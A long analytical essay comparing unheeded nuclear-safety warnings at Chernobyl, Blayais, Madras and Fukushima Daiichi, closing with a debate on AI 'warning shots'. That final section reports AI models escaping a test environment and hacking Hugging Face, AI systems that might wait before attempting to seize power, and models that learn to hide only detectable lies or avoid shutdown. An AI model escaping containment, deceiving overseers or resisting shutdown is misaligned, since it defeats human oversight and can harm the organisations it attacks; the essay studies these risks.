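According to the US-Asia Law Institute commentary *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the District Court saw the evaluation as a credible warning, while the High Court saw it as one opinion among many.

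The evidence supports both readings. The evaluation came from the government's official earthquake body, and TEPCO's own engineers had used it. But the evaluation included no fault model for the sea off Fukushima, and the government's disaster planners had left the scenario out. In 2003 the earthquake body rated its own forecast of where and how often such earthquakes would occur C for reliability, meaning "somewhat low".

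How reliable a warning has to be depends on what it would require people to do. As a rough guide, a precaution that works is worth its cost *C* if it prevents a loss *L* whose probability *p* satisfies:

*p* > *C* / *L*

TEPCO's engineers had estimated that a sea defence would cost tens of billions of yen. If *C* is 50 billion yen and *L* is the District Court's figure of 13.3 trillion, the threshold is about 0.4 per cent. Taken at face value, the evaluation implied a 5 or 6 per cent chance in 30 years of a tsunami earthquake on any given stretch of the trench. Someone who gave the evaluation only a one-in-ten chance of being right would still have arrived at 0.5 or 0.6 per cent, which is above the threshold.

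The calculation favors TEPCO's critics. Nobody knew in 2008 how large the loss would be, not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, and a wall might not have held. Japanese courts also do not use this formula to decide negligence. But it helps explain why judges who considered a reactor shutdown, which would have been extremely expensive, wanted firmer evidence than judges who considered watertight doors. Even a doubtful forecast was probably enough to justify installing doors and seals.

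### Whether a wall or watertight rooms would have worked

A wall built only where the 2008 calculation showed a need for one would have left much of the seafront open. The 2011 tsunami came directly over the seafront, so the Supreme Court majority was probably right that such a wall would not have prevented the accident.

TEPCO's critics had in mind a different wall, about 10 metres high, which the company's design subsidiary had modelled on ground at an elevation of 10 metres. If TEPCO had built it along the entire seafront, its top would have been at about 20 metres, while the water in 2011 reached 14 to 17 metres. Some water might still have come over, because water piles up against an obstacle, but far less.

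TEPCO also had little time to build a sea wall. Its engineers had estimated that construction would take four years, so a wall begun in the summer of 2008 would not have been ready until 2012. To have one ready before the March 2011 tsunami, TEPCO would have had to start building by March 2007, about a year before the 2008 calculation. After the accident, however, Chubu Electric planned to finish an 18-metre wall at its Hamaoka plant in well under two years, according to Acton and Hibbs. But by then few people were likely to object to the cost.

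Watertight doors would have been quicker to install, but TEPCO would have had to choose how much water they should withstand. Still water of depth *h* pushes on each metre of a wall's width with a force of:

*F* = ½ρ*gh*²

Here ρ is the density of seawater and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At the 2.6 metres calculated for Unit 4, the force is about 34 kilonewtons per metre. At the 4 to 5 metres that stood around most of the buildings in 2011, it is 80 to 126 kilonewtons per metre, roughly two and a half to four times as much. Moving water and debris add to the load, and Acton and Hibbs criticised the Japanese method for ignoring both. Outer doors built exactly to the estimate might well have burst, but doors designed with a generous margin could have stayed shut. The ventilation openings also needed sealing.

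Tokai Daini is the closest thing to a real test of whether better flood protection could have prevented the accident. Acton and Hibbs concluded that without the new walls and seals around its seawater pumps, the plant would almost certainly have lost all three diesel generators. But the wave there was only slightly higher than the old design value, whereas the wave at Fukushima Daiichi was more than twice that plant's design value.

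Moving generators uphill would not have been enough either. As the air-cooled diesels for Units 2 and 4 showed, TEPCO also had to protect the electrical panels and the cables connecting them to the generators. Unit 6 had all three protected, and its backup power worked, but Units 5 and 6 had been shut down long before the earthquake and produced much less decay heat than Units 1 to 3.

Portable generators and pumps, probably the cheapest option, would have helped some reactors more than others. Fuel damage began about 43 hours after the earthquake at Unit 3 and 77 hours after it at Unit 2, which left time to connect equipment stored on high ground. Unit 1 needed protection that worked almost at once. The explosion there also made the other reactors harder to save, because debris destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had laid to Unit 2.

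Keeping the switchgear rooms dry and protecting a generator, with portable equipment as backup, would probably have saved Units 2 and 3 and given Unit 1 a fair chance. The evidence that a sea wall would have worked is weaker. The Supreme Court majority focused on a wall because it considered walls the normal Japanese defence against tsunamis before 2011 and found no established practice of also waterproofing buildings. That may accurately describe Japanese practice, but France had been sealing its plants for years.

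### Why a court can acquit when an inquiry finds fault

An inquiry examines whether anything would have prevented the accident. The Investigation Committee said it was looking for ways to reduce the damage, whether or not the government was responsible. A court, however, has to connect a particular person's failure to the harm, step by step, based on what that person knew at the time.

An accident can be preventable without anyone being provably to blame. Invented numbers can illustrate this, although judges do not reach verdicts by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a court case depends on four points: that the defendant could have foreseen the flood, had a duty to act, could have finished the work in time, and would have prevented the accident by doing so. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Now suppose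 an inquiry considers three independent precautions, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. The probability that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent.

The rulings therefore did not establish that the accident was unavoidable. The Supreme Court's decision on the state's liability concerned what TEPCO would have built under a ministerial order, and the acquittals concerned whether three men were obliged to stop the reactors.

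The different standards only partly explain the conflicting rulings. In the shareholders' case, two courts applied the same law to the same executives and reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about how certain a warning must be before a company has to act on it. According to USALI, critics of the High Court's ruling argue that it in effect excuses executives who do nothing about serious known risks.

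## Why the warnings were not acted on

Sociologists, psychologists and accident investigators have tried to explain why people so often do little about warnings they have received. Their explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which ones fit Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. Sceptics reply that there is less to explain than it seems, because the warnings became clear only after the disasters.

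### Secrecy and divided organisations

Even competent people cannot correct a fault they have never heard of. After the Leningrad accident, one ministry withheld the findings from the ministry that ran Chernobyl. The IAEA's safety advisers later listed poor exchange of safety information among the broader causes of the 1986 disaster. Information can also fail to reach the right people without any policy of secrecy, as happened when the warning about Davis-Besse stalled between two departments of Babcock & Wilcox.

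If this explanation is right, better communication would have prevented the disasters. The explanation is fairly easy to test, because anyone who knew about a fault and did nothing about it is a counterexample.

### Production pressure and weak regulators

A plant earns money only while it runs, so its owner always has a reason to postpone a repair. The priority of keeping the plant running also affected the RBMK's shutdown system. The designers wrote that the usual rapid shutdown was unacceptable because RBMKs would supply a large share of the power on their grids. They planned to drop all the rods only if the plant lost its power supply completely, and to lower the power in a controlled way in other emergencies.

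The Shteynberg commission concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it kept electricity flowing, not by nuclear safety, which was its purpose. The commission cited the protection against low water in the steam drums as another example. The designers had operators change a setting by hand because an automatic change could have shut the reactor down.

The IAEA's advisers regarded pressure to meet production goals as inevitable, so they wanted a regulator with independence, resources and the power to enforce its decisions. The Soviet Union had no such regulator, and Japan's regulator, NISA, also lacked independence.

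Pressure from above can also affect whether people notice a warning. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

### Near misses that feel like successes

When luck prevents an accident, people may credit good design or good judgement. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

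In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. It can be reasonable to lower that estimate after a system survives a real test, but the participants seem to have taken the extra risk without that justification.

Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study in which specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as members of the public, choosing less insurance after a near miss.

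The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* distinguishes near misses that make a system look resilient from those that make it look vulnerable. People who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions than people who see it as a disaster that the system avoided.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dillon-Merrill cites a study of South Carolina in 1996, where many people evacuated for a hurricane that then missed the state. That experience had little influence on whether they evacuated for the next one. Studies of farmers have conflicting findings on whether near misses make them more or less careful, according to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on Irish agricultural students.

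### Anomalies that become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. On several flights of the space shuttle, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart. Normalisation of deviance can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything, so people inside the organisation find it hard to see.

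Measurements of the RBMK's void coefficient contradicted the design, but the plants ran anyway. The Shteynberg commission found that designers, operators and the regulator had all failed to give the discrepancy proper weight or look for a theoretical explanation.

Davis-Besse, where the 1977 near miss occurred, later provided another example. By 2002, boric acid leaking through small cracks had damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. Rust-coloured deposits had been growing and filters clogging, but the staff had become used to leaks. William Corcoran, a safety consultant writing for the National Academy of Engineering, argued that overlooking one anomaly may reveal only a gap in knowledge, but overlooking dozens raises doubts about the whole organisation.

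The British sociologist Barry Turner proposed a general theory of such processes in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters follow an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate without changing those beliefs. The designers of Chernobyl's later units, for example, accepted the lack of a full containment because they calculated that a broken pipe would give a child's thyroid a dose of only 21 millisieverts. They did not consider an accident that burst many fuel channels and lifted the reactor's cover.

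Turner also noticed that organisations dismiss complaints from outsiders, and that work on one well-understood problem can distract them from a worse one. Japan's regulator did something similar when it put the earthquake review ahead of the tsunami review.

### Accidents at other people's plants

Engineers can nearly always find a difference between their own plant and the one that had the accident. Two safety researchers, Richard Cook and David Woods, have called the habit of dismissing an accident because of such differences "distancing through differencing". The habit is hard to avoid because the differences are often real. Blayais had pressurized water reactors, while Fukushima had boiling water reactors. The designers of the Madras plant had not considered tsunamis, whereas Japan had experts who taught other countries about them.

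But a difference can also increase the danger. The Japanese precursor analysis had found the Blayais flood far more dangerous for reactors like those at Fukushima Daiichi.

CIR Magazine's *Nuclear Safety* quotes Brian Toft and Simon Reynolds, two writers on disasters, who define "active learning" as an organisation remedying a fault and not merely knowing about it. The Japanese study of Blayais was excellent research but did not yet meet that definition.

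### Accidents that no organisation could prevent

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, took a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some technologies, the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow argued that such systems will sometimes have serious accidents however well people run them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions.

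At Chernobyl, a safety device probably triggered the explosion. The control rods had to regulate the reactor's power, distribute it evenly and shut the reactor down in an emergency. Their position also changed the void coefficient. At low power, an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives some support to Perrow's doubts about calculation. It compares the losses that nuclear risk models predict with historical records and finds that the models largely underestimate the losses.

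Still, people can close a known path to disaster without foreseeing all the others. Thinkers50's *Management In The Age Of Meltdowns* accepts that people cannot predict every way a complex system may fail, but notes that smaller failures often reveal some of them beforehand. The Shteynberg commission also thought that emergencies in the RBMK were probably inevitable, but it blamed particular properties of the reactor, most of which engineers later corrected. Fukushima fits Perrow's theory less well, since engineers could see without subtle analysis that seawater would disable pumps and electrical panels.

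### How clear the warnings were beforehand

Sceptics doubt that there was much neglect. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and anyone who searches for precursors after a disaster is likely to find some.

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an event's outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes six versions of an experiment with about 370 students in Israel. The students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that one of the outcomes had happened, using a different outcome for each group.

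In one version, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. In all 24 comparisons, people who thought the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Its judged odds roughly doubled, and for some outcomes they rose three and a half times. Unlikely outcomes tended to gain the most.

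The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who thought the British had won rated a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats as highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much less relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they overestimated what they would have known.

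The size of this effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's results. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but the two from 2024 and 2025 did not.

The sceptics also argue that studying only accidents cannot show how often precursors lead to them. Corcoran wrote that severe accidents without precursors are rare. That may be true, but most precursors could still pass without an accident. By his own rule of thumb, events become about ten times as common with each step down in severity, so there would be roughly ten near misses and a hundred lesser lapses for every accident.

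Nuclear engineers have had far more warnings than anyone could treat as urgent. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes 1,250 events that its compilers considered significant for safety. That is more than 400 events for every one of the three power plant accidents that became widely known: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The true ratio is higher, because the database leaves out the many minor events.

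Emergency power and emergency core cooling were the systems most often affected, so an engineer who read about the diesels and pumps at Blayais was reading about one of the most common kinds of trouble.

Some events were much rarer than others. Using American data, *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) puts the loss of grid power at 0.031 per reactor per year and the total loss of cooling by service water at 0.00024. Among 400 reactors, that is about 12 grid failures a year but only one complete loss of service water in ten years. The loss of all the seawater pumps at Madras should therefore have stood out from routine news of grid failures.

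A simple count also treats every harmless event as a false alarm, even though some led to no disaster because people corrected the fault afterwards, as they did in France. The worst accidents may also differ from the rest. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) found that the largest events did not fit the statistical pattern of the others and that external factors accounted for 95 per cent of the risk.

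The best evidence against the sceptics comes from judgements written down before the disasters, which hindsight cannot have influenced. These include the Kurchatov Institute's 1983 warning and the high score that Japanese analysts gave Blayais in 2007.

Hindsight bias could easily influence opinions about the tsunami forecasts. If someone now thinks that in 2008 there was a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous tsunami at Fukushima, a rough correction is to divide the odds by 3.5, the largest effect Fischhoff found. That gives a chance of about 0.6 per cent, still slightly above the 0.4 per cent at which a sea defence would have been worth its estimated cost.

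### What a weak warning can justify

A warning does not have to be clear to be worth acting on. In the following example all the numbers are invented. One plant in 1,000 has a hidden weakness that will destroy it unless someone corrects the fault. A certain kind of anomaly occurs at half of the plants with the weakness and at 5 per cent of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plant with the anomaly has the weakness is:

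P(weakness | anomaly) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.01

The anomaly has raised the probability of a disaster tenfold, but 99 out of 100 such warnings are still false. Suppose the disaster would cost 50 billion euros and either of two remedies would prevent it.

| Remedy | Cost | Worth buying if the probability exceeds | Before the anomaly (0.1%) | After the anomaly (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
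| Watertight doors | €100 million | 0.2% | No | Yes |
| Long shutdown and rebuilding | €2.5 billion | 5% | No | No |

Among 10,000 such plants, about 505 would have the anomaly. Fitting doors at all of those 505 would cost about 50 billion euros and prevent five disasters costing 250 billion. Rebuilding those plants instead would cost more than 1.2 trillion euros and prevent the same five disasters.

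A second anomaly, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 9 per cent and justify even the rebuilding. Two letters about the same rod tests would count as one warning because they would not be independent.

The sceptics are right that many precursors could not justify closing a plant, but this does not excuse the failure to take inexpensive precautions. RBMK operators could have kept every control rod partly inserted, though this would have used more fuel, and TEPCO could have sealed its electrical rooms against flooding.

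### Testing the explanations against the cases

The table shows how far the response to each main warning got through the four steps of noticing, analysing, passing on and correcting. It lists Japan's response to the two floods separately because people there had the same evidence but had not been flooded themselves.

| Warning | Where the response broke off | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit badly |
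|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad accident, 1975 | Passing on, with the analysis unfinished and only some faults corrected | Secrecy, production pressure, weak regulator | Unavoidable complexity, since specialists had asked for a faster shutdown |
| Rod flaw, 1983 | Correcting; plant directors knew but operators did not | Tolerated anomaly, weak regulator | Secrecy between ministries |
| Blayais flood in France, 1999 | Nowhere after the flood, though correction took years | None needed | Near miss taken as proof of safety |
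| Madras flood in India, 2004 | Correcting; some protection was still missing in 2011 | Slow follow-up, for unclear reasons | Secrecy |
| The two floods as seen in Japan | Correcting, after analysis in 2006 and 2007 | Others' accidents dismissed, weak regulator | Secrecy |
| Japanese tsunami estimates, 2002–2008 | Analysing; TEPCO was still waiting for advice in 2011 | Real doubt, high cost, weak regulator | Near miss taken as proof of safety |

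Secrecy explains much of what went wrong after the Leningrad accident, but it does not explain why the control rod flaw and the tsunami estimate were neglected. NIKIET had written to Chernobyl's director about the flaw, and TEPCO's own engineers had calculated the 15.7-metre tsunami. In both countries some information was lost as it passed through the hierarchy, but the people who could have ordered repairs knew enough to do so.

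The near-miss theory explains these cases less well than its experimental support would suggest. A measurement revealed the rod flaw, and the Japanese estimates were calculations, so nobody had escaped an accident by luck. After the two real floods, French and Indian specialists looked for what might have gone wrong with more water, as Dillon-Merrill would expect people to do after a sign of vulnerability. Harmless experience did reassure people in a looser sense. Chernobyl's staff had run versions of the turbine test three times without an accident, and Japanese officials relied on their grid's good record.

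The gradual acceptance of anomalies explains the failure to act on warnings about the RBMK reactor better than it explains the failure at Fukushima. Soviet engineers tolerated for years a fault they had measured. When TEPCO's calculated tsunami height rose, the company raised or sealed pump motors, but it never questioned the assumption that the main site would stay dry.

A weak regulator could explain every Soviet and Japanese case in which a known danger was left in place. Production pressure alone explains less, because EDF also wanted to sell electricity and had scheduled its higher dike for 2002. After the flood, it faced pressure from a regulator, a member of parliament and an alarmed public. The comparison is imperfect, though, because France had just experienced a flood itself, which may have mattered as much as the strength of its institutions.

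In the Soviet and Japanese cases, people also judged the trigger unlikely and did not have to prove it. NIKIET assumed that enough rods would always be partly inserted. Japan's safety commission assumed that the grid and the diesels would not fail together, and TEPCO assumed that the sea would stay below 10 metres. Turner described beliefs of this kind, and an independent regulator could have demanded evidence for them. At Blayais, water had already come over the dike, so nobody at EDF could argue that it would not.

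The successful responses in Japan fit this pattern. Tokai Daini's owner had an outside estimate that exceeded the plant's design value, and TEPCO's staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been locked out of their emergency office.

Even direct experience did not always lead to broader changes. After the Leningrad accident, Soviet engineers dealt with the part that had failed but left the wider weakness in place, and TEPCO did the same after the 1991 leak. By contrast, the French review looked for other ways water might enter a plant, including at sites that had never flooded.

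## The debate over whether AI warning shots would be heeded

Many people who study the dangers of AI hope for a "warning shot", in which one system fails in an alarming but survivable way before another causes a catastrophe. They disagree about whether one will come in time, and whether people would then correct the underlying danger, as France largely did after Blayais, or fix only the part that had failed.

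### What counts as a warning shot

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that makes many of the relevant people, such as AI researchers and governments, substantially more worried about existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). To qualify, the event had to change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive.

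Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Kokotajlo's post that this was a high bar. He thought even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot about pandemics that could threaten humanity's survival. The later post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets an even higher bar, requiring that over half of policymakers want to stop AI development.

Both definitions count an event as a warning shot only if people act on it, which rules out asking whether a warning shot would be heeded. The Leningrad accident would not qualify. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term by the event itself, as a "non-existential public display of misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This definition is closer to the nuclear idea of a precursor, although the word "public" would still exclude Leningrad.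 A more useful definition for a comparison with reactors is any AI failure or near failure, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger and might prompt action.

People can still disagree about what an event reveals. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen remarked that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes his point that what one person considers a warning, another considers a minor bug. Soviet specialists disagreed in a similar way in 1983, when NIKIET considered the rod effect harmless in practice but the Kurchatov Institute suspected it was dangerous.

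### Incidents, tests and forecasts

A warning about AI can come from an incident that harms someone, a failure seen only in testing, or a theoretical forecast. The nuclear counterparts are, respectively, the flood at Madras, the 1983 rod measurements and TEPCO's tsunami calculation.

An incident is harder to deny than a test result or a forecast, but people can dispute whether it has any bearing on worse dangers. Researchers can repeat a test and vary its conditions, but sceptics can call the scenario contrived. A forecast gives the most time to prepare, but it mainly persuades people who already accept its assumptions.

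The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock took part in a study that asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that they said they would raise this to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

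The test result would therefore multiply the odds by about ten, while the disaster would multiply them by only two and a half, perhaps because the sceptics already believed AI could do great harm but doubted that it could escape human control. The sceptics were predicting their own reactions, and people might respond differently to real deaths.

Even the smaller change could matter. A low probability of disaster can justify an expensive precaution, as with the sea defence at Fukushima Daiichi, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than that accident.

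Officials seem to respond more to incidents than to test reports. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and members of Congress and fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) notes that they had largely ignored similar signals over the previous nine months, including an escape that Anthropic had described deep in a 244-page document. The paper suggests that the July case got attention partly because the developers themselves stressed its importance.

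### Reasons to expect useful warnings

Christiano expected many visible failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. Weaker systems are easier to catch and worse at judging what people will notice. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system might be skilled enough to attempt something dangerous but too weak in another respect to finish it. Developers would have a commercial reason to work on such failures, because customers would not want assistants that behave this way.

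But he also thought developers might gradually eliminate all failures except those of systems that wait for a good opportunity to betray their users. The earlier failures would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that society can adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and treat reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal in itself. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. According to a summary in the legal journal Jotwell, they think laws against such catastrophes would be premature because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets.

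*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later clarified that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. If so, companies, regulators and users would have many chances to step in. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes the "normal technology" premise that advanced AI will spread slowly.

The French flood review supports the case for resilience, because EDF could seal its basements without knowing when the next storm would come. The hacking of Hugging Face fits that case less well, because OpenAI was still testing one of the two models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But most existing AI rules do not cover what developers do with models internally, as the policy expert Peter Wallich says in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking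 incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster, as when they repaired computers before the year 2000, tracked asteroids and, under the American Nunn-Lugar programme, secured Soviet weapons after the Cold War. *Warning shots* (2026), a post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will take AI seriously once they realise that it threatens their own lives. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But the United States responded by building the bomb, so the example also shows that fear of a technology can speed up its development.

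Several smaller warnings might lead to regulation even if a single one would not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the July incident might not be enough by itself, but that it came only months after another model's hacking ability had alarmed American policymakers.

### Reasons to expect little change

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regarded COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. After the pandemic, he wanted governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". Only a few researchers had an interest in continuing the research, whereas enormous economic forces favour AI. He argued that if governments could not manage this easier case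 after millions of deaths, they would not manage AI.

Several readers objected that COVID-19 was only one example. One had found it surprisingly easy to influence British pandemic policy, and another wrote that campaigners normally expect to need 6 to 10 years to pass major legislation. COVID-19 is also a flawed test, because scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. It was a clear warning about pandemics but a doubtful precursor for this kind of research, so Soares's evidence supports pessimism about ambiguous warnings more than about clear ones.

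Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky later raised a different worry in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NASA's engineers understood the Apollo 1 spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed its crew, and to redesign the craft. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer instead retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong.

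Such a repair can hide a fault. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies developers can detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how governments could respond to an emergency with something better than "shallow, local patches". After the Leningrad accident, Soviet engineers similarly patched the RBMK without fixing the underlying fault.

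The most dangerous systems might give no warning. Kokotajlo thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could frighten people but would fail if it tried to seize power. A system in that range would probably realise it would fail, and wait. He put the chance of an exception, in which a system with little to gain from waiting risks an escape attempt and partly succeeds, at about 5 per cent.

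Christiano thought this range was much wider if a warning shot only had to kill or frighten many people. He seems to have been right, since the July incident alarmed officials without coming anywhere near a seizure of power. Kokotajlo's argument remains serious for systems that can judge their own chances of success.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker system. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, after which developers argue that the world needs better AI to defend itself. Something similar followed the July incident, when Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share AI security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. An article in Lawfare noted that the breach also worked as a product demonstration.

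### Why a race can weaken a warning

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to explain why competitors might ignore even a terrible danger. Suppose two developers are racing to build an AI that would give the winner a prize *W* and the loser a smaller amount *S*. Whoever deploys it first, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Leaving out development costs, a simplified version of each developer's choice is:

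Deploy first: (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

Let the rival deploy first: (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

The advantage of going first is the difference, (1 − *p*)(*W* − *S*). The harm from the catastrophe, *D*, cancels out because the developer would suffer it either way, so a warning shot that convinces both developers that *D* is larger does not change the advantage. In this simplified version, a warning shot that raises their estimate of *p* from 1 to 10 per cent reduces the advantage by only about 9 per cent.

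The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan cites another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race at all. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the winner's gain. Tan also finds that governments could remove the incentive to deploy recklessly by making developers liable for the harm or by having the winner share the prize. A warning shot could therefore still help by leading governments to change the rules, even if it did not make the competitors more cautious.

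### Testing a checklist on the nuclear cases

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a post that favours halting the development of more advanced AI, lists eight conditions for a successful warning. The first is that the event must be likely to happen. The table applies the other seven to a nuclear warning that people neglected and one that they heeded.

| Condition | Rod tests, 1983 | Blayais flood, 1999 |
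|---|---|---|
| Timely: people still have time to respond | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | No | Yes |
| Sudden: people experience a distinct moment | No | Yes |
| Unexpected: it contradicts their beliefs | Partly; NIKIET called the effect known | Partly; EDF knew the dike was too low |
| Attribution: people blame the technology | Only specialists knew | Yes, the plant's flood protection |
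| Backlash: people turn against further development | No | Little |
| Response available: a remedy has advocates | Yes | Yes |

The checklist separates the two cases fairly well, mainly because the flood was sudden and visible. But France corrected the fault without much backlash and kept its reactors running. The post requires backlash because it assumes that only restraints on AI development would prevent an existential disaster. Someone who thinks better safeguards could be enough has less reason to require backlash.

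Preparation also matters. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, recalls in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that ChatGPT alarmed her because she had already spent years thinking about what such a system would mean. EDF had likewise planned a higher dike before the storm.

### How people use Chernobyl in the debate

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, about a private conversation with the head of an AI company. Russell said that in the executive's view "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. He said in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive did not expect governments to intervene before such a disaster. The account is second-hand and Russell did not name the executive, but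 it fits his wider concern that regulators are falling behind, which Fortune (2026) reported the same month.

Tangermann, citing The Economist, writes in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* that other executives fear such a disaster because it could turn the public against AI. Just Security makes a similar argument, using Three Mile Island as an example. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it.

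Chernobyl is an odd model for a warning shot because it was the disaster itself, and the warnings were the earlier Leningrad accident and control rod tests. The disaster led to repairs of the other RBMK reactors, but 25 years later Japan still had reactors that a flood could disable. An AI disaster might similarly lead governments to correct the fault that caused it and leave other dangerous faults in place.

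Saarinen's *Invisible Risk* draws a more useful lesson from Chernobyl and recommends independent oversight and mandatory incident reporting for AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns against relying too heavily on the accident even for lessons about nuclear safety, partly because few countries use RBMK reactors.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The control rod flaw was a physical fault in a reactor built to run for decades, so a repair in 1984 would have protected Chernobyl Unit 4 for the rest of its life. Developers replace AI models within months, and a correction to one model may not carry over to the next. If a law takes 6 to 10 years to pass and a developer releases a new model every six months, the developer will release 12 to 20 models before the law passes.

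Replacement also makes some corrections much quicker than building a sea defence. Kahn and Forlini report that US export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, and that the government lifted the restrictions two weeks later, after the company strengthened one model's safeguards.

AI failures are easier to reproduce than reactor accidents. Nobody could rerun the Leningrad accident with a little more xenon, but researchers can test copies of a model in the same situation thousands of times. If the developer publishes the model, outsiders can run these tests too. Copies of a model also share the same faults, so one failure can reveal a weakness in all of them, but they may also all fail at once.

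Outsiders have much less access to unpublished models. After the July incident, Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, urged OpenAI to share far more detail "so we can learn from it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the complete record of what the models had done (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). Engineers at Chernobyl had wanted similar information about the Leningrad reactor accident.

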